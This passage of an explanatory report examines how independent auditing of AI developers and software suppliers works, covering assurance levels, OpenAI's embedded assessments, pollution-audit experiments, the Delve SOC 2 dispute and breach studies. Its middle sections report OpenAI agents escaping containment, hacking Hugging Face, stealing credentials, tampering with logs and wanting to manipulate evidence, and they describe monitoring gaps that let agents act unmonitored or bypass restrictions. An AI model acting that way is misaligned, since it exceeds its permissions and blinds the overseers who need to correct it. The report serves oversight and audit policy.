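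They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. With heavy investment, they estimated, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain. Their rough cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

The paper proposing the scheme lists among its authors staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such audits and are three of the four organisations that OpenAI engaged in November 2026. These staff know current practice, but they also have an interest in developers buying more audits.

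### A first attempt at whole companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) rather than particular models. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what its models could do, how fast they were improving, and how the company used and monitored AI internally.

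METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report.

This exercise covers internal use, which a product test misses, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals, regardless of model releases. But METR had to rely on the companies for much of its information about monitoring. Such information is AAL-1 evidence, even though the questions cover more of the company than AAL-1 requires. A developer that sincerely believed its monitoring worked would have told METR so, and the events of that summer showed that such a belief can be badly wrong.

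### Six days with the logs

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to confine to a closed environment broke into Hugging Face. The harm came from OpenAI's own tests, so a customer could not have discovered it by examining the products OpenAI sold. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been hacking through other systems for two months without anyone realising.

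OpenAI investigated the incident itself and also let in three outsiders, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. The Indian Express describes the terms:

- OpenAI limited the investigation to the week in which the agents attacked Hugging Face.
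- The researchers could study the agents' logs only while in OpenAI's offices.
- OpenAI first invited them for two days, starting on 29 July, then asked them back twice. They spent six days there in total.
- OpenAI eventually shared more than 1,000 transcripts, which were so long that the researchers used AI models to analyse them.

The investigators used AI models similar to the ones that had carried out the attack, and the agents' reasoning often swayed these models. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous". Time was also a problem. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, said they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on their last day in the office. If they had left after the original two days, their report would presumably have missed this.

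Even under these terms, the outsiders found details that OpenAI's report left out. The Business Times' *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks* notes that OpenAI wrote only of "agents", while the outsiders counted about 700, a figure OpenAI then confirmed. They also found that one in five of the agents they examined expressed clear interest in manipulating evidence.

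The 91-page report is strong evidence about that week, because it is based on the agents' own records and OpenAI accepted its central number, but it is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's security overall. OpenAI's shorter report, which covers the full two months, describes two incidents on 19 July in which agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. In one, they stole credentials and tampered with the company's cloud systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks this compromise probably matters more than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem.

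The investigators had better evidence than AAL-1 requires, but they had less time and a much narrower subject. The investigation could be rated AAL-1 at most, and only for its conclusions about that week.

### When the developer doesn't know either

The four levels differ mainly in how well they guard against a company that makes mistakes or lies. The July incident shows that a company may also be unaware of a problem. An auditor who had asked OpenAI's staff in June whether agents were escaping from their tests could have received honest, confident answers that were false, and interviewing every department wouldn't have helped.

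Logs are better evidence, but both reports found that agents had also tried to delete or alter records of their actions. OpenAI says the tampering didn't ultimately affect the records its automated graders reviewed.

This is a problem even for AAL-3, where Brundage and colleagues have auditors assume the monitoring works as intended. Tamper-evident records appear only at AAL-4, as a defence against a dishonest company. The July incident suggests that an honest company needs them too, and that auditors should ask for them well before anyone attempts the rest of AAL-4. They could start by asking the company to keep a copy of the agents' logs on a system the agents can't reach.

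### Two researchers for three weeks

During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research were also testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes this pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each organisation sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

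They found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. In some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could disclose that a company had made redactions. This time they couldn't do so independently, so readers of the summary can't be sure whether something important is missing. METR and Redwood agreed to these terms but said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

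OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's statement does not cover flaws that affect anything other than production safeguards, so some of those may remain unpatched.

Skilled evaluators found serious flaws in the monitoring system and OpenAI accepted the findings, so the flaws were almost certainly real. The only evidence that they have been fixed is OpenAI's own statement. The evaluators examined the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so their findings may already have been out of date when the summary appeared on 22 October.

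The auditors' access to code and staff was close to what AAL-2 requires. The rest of the audit was much closer to AAL-1, with two people spending three weeks on one system. An auditor aiming for AAL-2 would at least have gone back to test the fixes.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, whose staff will work inside the company.

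ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give the details of each assignment:

| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed; then, under a preliminary agreement, the monitoring system again |
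| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment after training, and what it could improve |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed terms. Six Apollo staff will spend four months on the work, a total of 24 person-months, compared with about one and a half for the summer pilot. OpenAI will give them selected models, including unreleased ones, along with versions saved during training, training data, test results and records from its monitoring systems.

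Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning models' attempts to undermine the measures that keep them under control. The claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement, are that training did not reward models for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims are much better than "our models are safe" because Apollo could find any of them false. Apollo's answer on the fourth claim also limits how much anyone should believe a favourable answer on the third. If models can plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, a search of the records that finds no attempts is weak evidence that none took place.

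### Who may speak, and what may be published

Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An engineer who wanted to tell them about a skipped safety check would have to do so with the company's knowledge, and might well keep quiet. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

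Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She is right that employees don't work under these limits. But the limits don't by themselves rule out AAL-2, because Brundage and colleagues require access to internal communications only from AAL-3 upwards.

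The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian news article, reports that OpenAI may restrict Apollo's access to some information for security or technical reasons, or to protect its intellectual property.

Apollo will publish two reports. Mowshowitz quotes its account of what they may contain:

- OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable.
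- Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.
- Apollo can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.
- If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The rule on employees weakens one of the main advantages of AAL-2. Auditors interview staff partly to find out where practice differs from the company's official account, but under this rule they may need the company to confirm any difference before publishing it. The interviews are still useful. If an engineer says a check was skipped, Apollo can't rely on that statement, but it can look for the gap in the records and publish what it finds there.

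Apollo's right to report a refusal improves on the summer pilot, because readers can draw their own conclusions if the report states that OpenAI declined to attest to something. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors themselves assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards already provide.

OpenAI points out that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and says it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists and considers the partners credible, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem fair.

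### How far 2026 practice got

Matching the published terms to the four levels takes some judgement, and the levels given to the November agreements are based on planned rather than completed work.

| Work | Likely level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four developers | AAL-1 | Much of the evidence came from the companies |
| Hugging Face investigation | AAL-1 at most, for one week's events | Direct evidence, but six days and a scope set by OpenAI |
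| METR and Redwood pilot | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 access | One system, three weeks, fixes not verified |
| Apollo, November | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Months of work with internal evidence, but restricted interviews and a narrow subject |
| METR, November | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | METR sets its own priorities, but within one training run |
| Transluce, November | Probably AAL-1 | It reviews one kind of test that OpenAI runs |
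| Goodfire, November | None | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| Anthropic's pledge | None | A promise of access isn't yet an assessment |

Apollo and METR fall short of AAL-2 mainly because that level also covers a company's broader practices. Auditors would check, for example, whether managers followed the release procedure and whether customers get the same model that was examined. A team can learn a great deal about one training run without learning either.

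Goodfire's work may do more for OpenAI's security than some of the others', because its findings go directly to the people who can fix problems. But outsiders can't use it as assurance in the same way. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

The forecast that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 was a little optimistic. By the end of November, the most advanced developer-level work had AAL-2 access in some places, but none of it clearly met the full definition.

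A more immediate problem for the insurer is that OpenAI's first phase concentrates on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. It therefore mostly concerns unintended behaviour, one of the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover. As described, none of the four assignments addresses whether a thief could copy the model's weights or whether a fraudster's email could fool a customer's agent, so even a perfect report from Apollo would neither strengthen nor weaken the insurer's main claim.

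If Apollo found that OpenAI's models sometimes hide what they are doing, the insurer would have good reason to distrust an agent's explanation for a payment and to rely more on the software that checks payments from outside the agent.

### What the law adds

OpenAI presents the November agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary. A company that volunteers for an assessment can negotiate its scope, and the assessors know they may need the company's goodwill for the next one.

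Laws and codes can at least settle which risks a developer has to deal with. Brundage and colleagues compared their four categories with two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

| Risk | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Partly covered | Fully covered |
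| Unintended behaviour | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Information security | Fully covered | Fully covered |
| Social effects, such as addiction | Not covered | Partly covered |

Information security, which includes theft of weights, is the only category that both columns cover fully, and it is largely absent from the November assignments. But the table shows only which risks the texts address. A law can cover a risk by requiring a company to write and publish a policy, which is much weaker than having an outsider check whether the company follows it.

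Some members of Congress want to go further. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic representative from Virginia, has said developers should be required to report incidents and containment failures. He co-sponsors the proposed FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. He thinks the Hugging Face incident could prompt legislation. Drug regulation offers a precedent, since American law began to require approval of new drugs before sale only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

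Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. They think governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, but that a purely private system could lead to audits done for show. They propose a body modelled on the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of American companies. It would set standards for AI auditors and could withdraw the accreditation of bad ones. At the two highest levels, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit.

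Lawsuits are another way to get information from a developer. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may well dispute the count. A plaintiff can ask a judge to order the company to hand over internal messages, whereas an embedded assessor has to ask OpenAI for them.

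## How far auditors are independent

OpenAI set many of the terms on which outsiders examined it in 2026. Suppliers of ordinary software often have at least as much control over their outside examiners.

An auditor is independent to the extent that the audited company can't influence what the auditor finds and reports. To judge this, a reader can ask who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who controls publication and who checks the auditor's work. Three documents in the insurer's file come from outside examiners:

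| Question | SOC 2 report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Red-team summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the examiner? | The supplier | The supplier | Presumably the supplier |
| Who pays? | The supplier | The supplier | Presumably the supplier |
| Who sets the scope? | The supplier's managers | The supplier, within the standard's rules | Unknown |
| Who controls publication? | The supplier | The supplier, which can keep the full audit report to itself | The supplier |
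| Who checks the examiner? | Other accountants, in peer review | An accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited | Nobody, as far as the committee knows |

The AICPA's independence rule for accountants doesn't stop a client from choosing and paying them.

Independence is different from competence. An accountant with no ties to the supplier may never have heard of prompt injection, and an honest opinion of the agent from that accountant would be of little use. The supplier's own engineers may know how to fool the agent but have good reason not to tell a customer.

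### Why the client's money might matter

The argument that payment by the audited company biases reports has five premises:

1. The company chooses its auditor and can choose another one next year.
2. It gains more from a favourable report than from an accurate one.
3. It can find out which auditors are lenient.
4. Auditors want to keep their clients.
5. Readers can't tell a lenient auditor's report from a strict auditor's, so leniency costs the auditor little.

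If all five are true, lenient auditors will win business from strict ones, and reports will on average be too favourable, even if nobody lies. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological work suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

Suppliers choose their SOC 2 accountants, and the accountants want repeat business. A supplier may prefer a favourable report to an accurate one even if it fears a break-in and wants to know its weaknesses, because it can learn about them from a private test and still want a clean report to show customers.

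The argument depends most on readers being unable to tell which auditors are lenient. If they could, they would ignore those auditors' reports, and suppliers would have no reason to buy them.

Credit ratings provide some evidence for the argument. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one of them, and investors paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

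### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested the argument in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new licence every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports.

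Despite this, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants paid about 24,000 for an audit on average, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The old system continued for 240 of them, and the other 233 got a new one:

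- *Random assignment.* The researchers drew lots to decide which auditor each plant had to use.
- *Central payment.* The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund, regardless of what the report said.
- *Back-checks.* Staff from independent engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again at the same places for a random 20% of readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
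- *Bonuses.* In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some plants in the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. They could then compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
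| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over actual compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | about 5 percentage points |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors often seem to have invented a reading low enough to pass but not so low that it looked odd. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

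Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system. These firms could therefore measure pollution competently but didn't report it honestly when the plant was paying them. The comparison also shows that the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the new system.

Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants in the old system, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this difference, and limiting the weight of the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator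 saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so plants slightly above it had less reason to change.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every plant in the new group got all of them. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate.

### From chimneys to AI agents

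The experiment is strong evidence that auditors can report falsely when clients choose and pay them. It doesn't show how often SOC 2 accountants or red-team testers do so, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The regulator in Gujarat trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them, whereas a customer may read a SOC 2 report closely and ask questions.

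Back-checks would work for only some security claims. A second accountant could easily check whether 25 changes to the agent's permissions each had a reviewer. But if a second red team fools the agent after the first one failed, the first team may have been honest but less skilled or less lucky.

The effect on pollution may be the hardest to reproduce, because the regulator in Gujarat could shut a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and did so fairly often. A software supplier with a bad audit report usually risks losing some customers, and only if it shows them the report.

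### Seals that attract the wrong companies

Plants in Gujarat had to be audited, but most suppliers of AI systems can choose whether to seek a certificate. If a certificate is easy to get, the result may be what economists call adverse selection, where the companies most eager for it are those with the most to hide.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found this pattern among websites that displayed a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online trustworthiness. Edelman's earlier summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, gives figures for a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites. According to data from SiteAdvisor, a service that rated website safety, 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for popularity and, roughly,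 for type of site.

The certification seal gave visitors reason to trust a site slightly less, although about 95% of the certified sites were fine. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's conclusion, saying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's result, because a site can improve and still be worse than sites that never applied. TRUSTe's standards concerned privacy and the use of personal information, so a site could meet them and be unsafe in other ways. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about what the seal was supposed to mean.

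The result probably applies best to optional badges that companies can get with little work. It applies less to SOC 2, because large customers often demand a report from every supplier. This demand weakens adverse selection, but it also makes having a report less informative. An audit that is hard for a weak company to pass can instead attract companies that know they are secure. Edelman contrasts TRUSTe with a rival seal, BBBOnline, so the study is not evidence against all certification.

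### Reputation, licences and lawsuits

Auditors can reasonably reply that a firm signing false reports could lose its reputation, its licence and a lot of money in court, and that no single client is worth that. This reply is strongest for a large firm with thousands of clients, since one scandal could cost it far more than one audit fee.

Each of these restraints depends on somebody discovering the false report. Auditors in Gujarat could lose their licences, but that threat did little good while nobody checked their readings for accuracy. People who read audit reports value an auditor's reputation for strictness, but clients choose the auditor, and some of them prefer one known for leniency.

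The auditor may not bear the liability either. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that a company that trusted a flawed certification may itself have to answer to courts and regulators. The insurer could bear the loss from a false report about its supplier as well as the loss from the fraud.

The restraints on auditors work better when someone checks their reports. Duflo and colleagues found tentative evidence that auditors in the old system reported more accurately after a recent back-check at one of their plants, even though their clients still chose and paid them.

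### What is known about Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous author writing as Deepdelver accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, of faking much of the process (Deepdelver 2026, *Delve*). The author claims to work for one of Delve's customers and to have collaborated with others. The dispute began in December 2025, when customers received an email linking to a spreadsheet of leaked audit reports.

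| Allegation | Delve's answer | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence | Independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports | Disputed |
| Delve gave customers fake evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened | It doesn't fake evidence, and templates are standard in the industry | Disputed |
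| The same text appears in 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports | Standardisation is inherent in compliance frameworks | Delve's chief executive confirmed that there was a leak but said the reports remained valid |
| Over six months, more than 99% of customers used one of two audit firms, which approved whatever they received | Customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network of accredited firms | Disputed |

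The answers come from Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* and from two later statements, one of which accuses the author of cherry-picking screenshots. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the chief executive confirmed the leak.

Delve says that it doesn't sign audit reports, but this doesn't answer the author's main allegation, which is that Delve drafted them for others to sign. Delve also says that auditors test the controls independently. This contradicts the author's account, so at least one of them is wrong. The auditors' working papers could settle the question, since they should show who tested what, and when.

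Development Corporate, a business blog, reports that identical boilerplate text, including grammatical errors, appeared in 99.8% of the 494 reports, or 493 of them. This doesn't necessarily mean that the reports were nearly identical throughout.

The shared text matters more in some parts of a report than in others. All SOC 2 reports on Security use the same criteria, and two small companies with the same cloud host might honestly describe their controls in the same words. Identically worded conclusions from one auditor about hundreds of different companies would be much harder to explain.

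Uniformly good results would be suspicious too. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, suggests that "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should at least make readers curious. If each company independently had a 1 in 20 chance of an incident worth reporting, the chance of finding none among 100 companies would be about 0.6%.

By the author's account, Delve's service was cheap, like the audits in Gujarat. Delve allegedly first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then offered it for $6,000 with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Paying the penetration testers $30 an hour would use up the $6,000 and leave nothing for the accountant. The author says the company never received the penetration test, although its public security page, hosted by Delve, listed one.

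Delve has since left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. One of Delve's founders described this as "parting ways", according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the fraud allegations, and the departure does not prove them.

### What peer review can catch

The latest official step relevant to the affair seems to be the AICPA's May 2026 guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other accounting firms' work. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) describes the guidance but doesn't mention Delve. In the article, an AICPA vice-president says that some firms rely too heavily on compliance platforms and fail to apply the professional judgement that the standards require.

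According to the guidance, reviewers often need more than a single SOC 2 file. They should find out how the audit firm uses outside platforms, whether it finishes its audits implausibly fast and whether it adapts them to each client. If something looks wrong, they might take about five files from different partners and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's.

An audit that doesn't respond to the client's particular risks breaks professional standards. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across clients are a sign of this. A reviewer who finds them will probably call the audits "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its procedures or let an outsider review its completed work. Under these standards, an accountant who ran the same tests for every Delve customer would be at fault even if all of Delve's evidence was genuine.

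Comparing five files works well for catching a firm that copies nearly all its reports, but less well if the firm copies only some of them, because the reviewer needs at least two copies in the sample to notice the resemblance. If half of the firm's reports are copies of one another, five files chosen at random will contain at least two copies 81% of the time. If a fifth are copies, the figure is 26%.

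Peer reviewers will also have trouble detecting well-made forgeries, because they examine the accountant's files. A convincing fake screenshot, different for each client, could get past them as easily as it got past the accountant. Only inspecting the client's systems would be likely to expose it. Peer review doesn't cover compliance platforms or red-team testers unless they are accounting firms.

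From June 2026, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming peer reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early. The AICPA also has experts recheck some reviewers' conclusions. These steps should make peer review stricter, but the supplier will still choose and pay its accountant.

### Changing who chooses, pays and checks

Random assignment would stop a supplier from shopping for a lenient auditor, but auditing AI security takes particular skills. A random draw from all licensed accountants could assign the claims agent to someone who has never tested an AI agent. The draw would have to be from a shorter list of people with proven skill, and someone would have to decide who belongs on it.

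Pooled fees would prevent the supplier from making payment depend on the result. The fixed fee has to cover the cost of proper work, or auditors will cut corners as they did in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform depend on one another. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe, and an auditor who is checked but relies on clients for future work still benefits from a reputation for leniency.

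A public register could list every SOC 2 audit with its auditor, dates, scope and type of opinion. Customers could then see if a four-person firm had signed 300 clean reports in six months. The accusations against Delve show why this would help, because customers could compare hundreds of reports only after somebody leaked them. The register could leave out security details, which suppliers have good reasons to keep confidential. It should also list audits that a supplier abandoned, or suppliers could hide bad results by stopping early. No experiment comparable to the one in Gujarat shows how well such a register would work.

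An inspector of auditors can read working papers that customers never see. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created one in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, for the auditors of public companies. It decides who may audit these companies, investigates complaints and sets fines. Three former heads of the American securities regulator also supported making companies change auditors at regular intervals, but the law didn't require it. Companies still pay their own auditors, so inspection reduces the temptation to be lenient less than changing who pays would. An inspector who repeated some of the tests could find things that a review of the files can't.

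Brundage and colleagues propose outside payment for audits of AI developers only at the top two levels of assurance. This seems sensible as a start, since inspection requires fewer changes to the market than a new way of paying for audits.

Insurers could try a version of the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. Suppose 40 insurers use 20 claims agents among them. They could pay into a common fund, agree on a list of skilled testing firms and pick one at random for each agent. A second firm could then retest four of the agents, without the original testers knowing which.

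The insurers would set the scope and receive the full reports, including the failures. The suppliers would have to agree to this, but 40 customers together can ask for more than a single customer can. When the second firm finds an attack that the first one missed, the insurers should check the first firm's records before blaming it, to see whether it made the attempts it reported. That is easier to establish than whether it should have thought of a better one.

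## Whether audited organisations are more secure

A buyer that accepts a supplier because of its clean report is usually relying on an inference like this:

1. The supplier has a clean report.
2. Organisations with clean reports have working controls.
3. Working controls prevent most breaches.
4. So the supplier is less likely to suffer a breach than a company without a report.

The conclusion would still follow if controls prevented only some breaches. But it also depends on the unstated premise that companies without reports are less likely to have those controls.

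### Certified companies with gaps

HITRUST, an American certification organisation, reviews every assessment under its scheme, so it can see how often certified companies fall short. It can certify a company that has only partly met some requirements, and may then ask for a corrective action plan. HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026) shows that 65% of assessments for its most demanding certificate led to at least one such plan in 2025, as did 28% of those for its simplest. Companies most often failed the requirement to periodically review who has access to what.

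The second premise is therefore roughly true if it means "most controls work", but false if it means all of them.

There is less evidence on ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, cites a 2022 study that found certification had mixed effects on the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators.

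### How much controls help

Gandal and colleagues also tested the third premise themselves, using data from a compulsory Israeli government survey in 2020–21. They studied 993 private firms that knew about a 2017 government guide to cyber defence. Each firm reported which of 20 controls it used and whether it had to handle a cyber attack in the previous 12 months.

Firms with more controls reported more incidents, as an earlier study of American hospitals had also found. This is probably because firms buy protection after an attack, and attractive targets buy more of it.

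To get round this problem, Gandal and colleagues compared the 384 firms that said they had fully implemented the guide with the 609 that hadn't. Firms that followed the guide had probably installed their controls before the 12 months in question. In this comparison, firms with more controls had fewer incidents. For large firms that sold online and used cloud services, having all six of the most basic controls, such as two-factor login and up-to-date software, reduced the probability of an incident from 80% to 42%.

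That is a reduction of nearly half, which may be an overestimate. Before any adjustments, 42% of the firms that implemented the guide had an incident, compared with 49% of the others, and they had an average of 15.8 controls, compared with 14.7. The method in effect divides the 7-point gap in incidents by the gap of 1.1 controls, and so assumes that each extra control prevents incidents at about 6% of firms. If the firms that implemented the guide also had better managers, the method attributes the effect of better management to the controls. The survey also counted attempted attacks, which most controls can't prevent, so these figures aren't breach rates.

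Insurance claims are closer to what a buyer cares about. Marsh McLennan, which owns a large insurance broker, compared cyber claims with clients' answers to a questionnaire about their controls. It found that automated hardening, in which software keeps computers in a secure configuration, had by far the strongest link with fewer incidents (Marsh McLennan, 2023). Marsh McLennan's *Incident Response Planning Emerges as a Key Cybersecurity Control* (2025) reports that organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious cyber event than those that didn't. TechIntelPro adds that login methods designed to resist phishing reduced the likelihood of a breach by 9% compared with ordinary two-factor login.

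These are Marsh McLennan's own figures, and the clients described their own controls. StrategicRISK's *New analysis reveals which cybersecurity controls are most effective* explains that the 2023 ranking rests on correlation. A rehearsal mainly helps once an attacker has got in, so the 13% for rehearsals may partly reflect that firms that rehearse also look after their computers.

So there is decent evidence that controls reduce incidents, but none of these studies shows that they prevent most breaches.

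### Stricter auditors, slightly fewer breaches

Liu (2025), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, provides some of the best evidence that auditing itself makes a difference. The PCAOB, the regulator of company auditors, began inspecting different audit firms in the United States at different times. Liu could therefore compare clients of auditors already inspected with clients of auditors still waiting for an inspection. Data breaches became less likely among clients of the inspected auditors.

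In a 2023 working paper, Liu estimates the drop at 0.4 percentage points a year, or about a fifth. The result is significant only at the 10% level. Liu took the breach data from a public record kept by a non-profit, not from anyone who sells audits.

All the companies in this comparison had an auditor, so the result compares strict auditing with less strict auditing. The audits were also financial, and financial audits examine computer controls only as far as the accounts depend on them. Only a quarter of the breaches involved hacking or malware. The rest included lost laptops and data sent to the wrong person, which an accountant's checklist may prevent better than it prevents attacks.

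### The missing study of SOC 2

None of the studies cited here compares breaches at companies with and without SOC 2 reports. The closest, *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits* (Schoenfeld, 2024), looks at which companies get these audits. About 29% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had a SOC audit, and companies whose business depends on technology were more likely to have one. Most didn't list their SOC status online, which makes it hard to match reports with breaches.

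Companies paid about $900,000 a year for SOC audits. Schoenfeld argues in *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* that if managers choose rationally, the benefit must be at least that large. But much of the benefit could be contracts with customers who demand a report, so the fee doesn't show how much security the company gets. An earlier version of the paper, *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* (2020), notes that the audits don't guarantee against breaches and that audit firms typically can't be held liable when breaches occur.

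### No certified companies among the largest breaches

Sellers of certification sometimes point out that no certified company appears on a list of major breaches. PECB, a certification business, makes this claim in the title of *No ISO 27001 Certified Companies Among Largest Data Breaches 2014-2015*. HITRUST found that none of the 50 largest American healthcare breaches published in 2025 occurred in an environment it had certified.

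The claim that no certified company has suffered a huge breach means little unless we know what share of companies are certified. According to an ISO survey that PECB cites, about 24,000 companies worldwide had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in 2014. Suppose that one in 50 of the companies large enough to suffer a huge breach was certified. Even if certification had no effect, there would be a 67% chance that none of 20 such breaches hit a certified company.

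A thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches. Every organisation in a sample like this has had a breach, so the comparison can't show whether certified organisations have fewer breaches.

### What HITRUST's 99.62% measures

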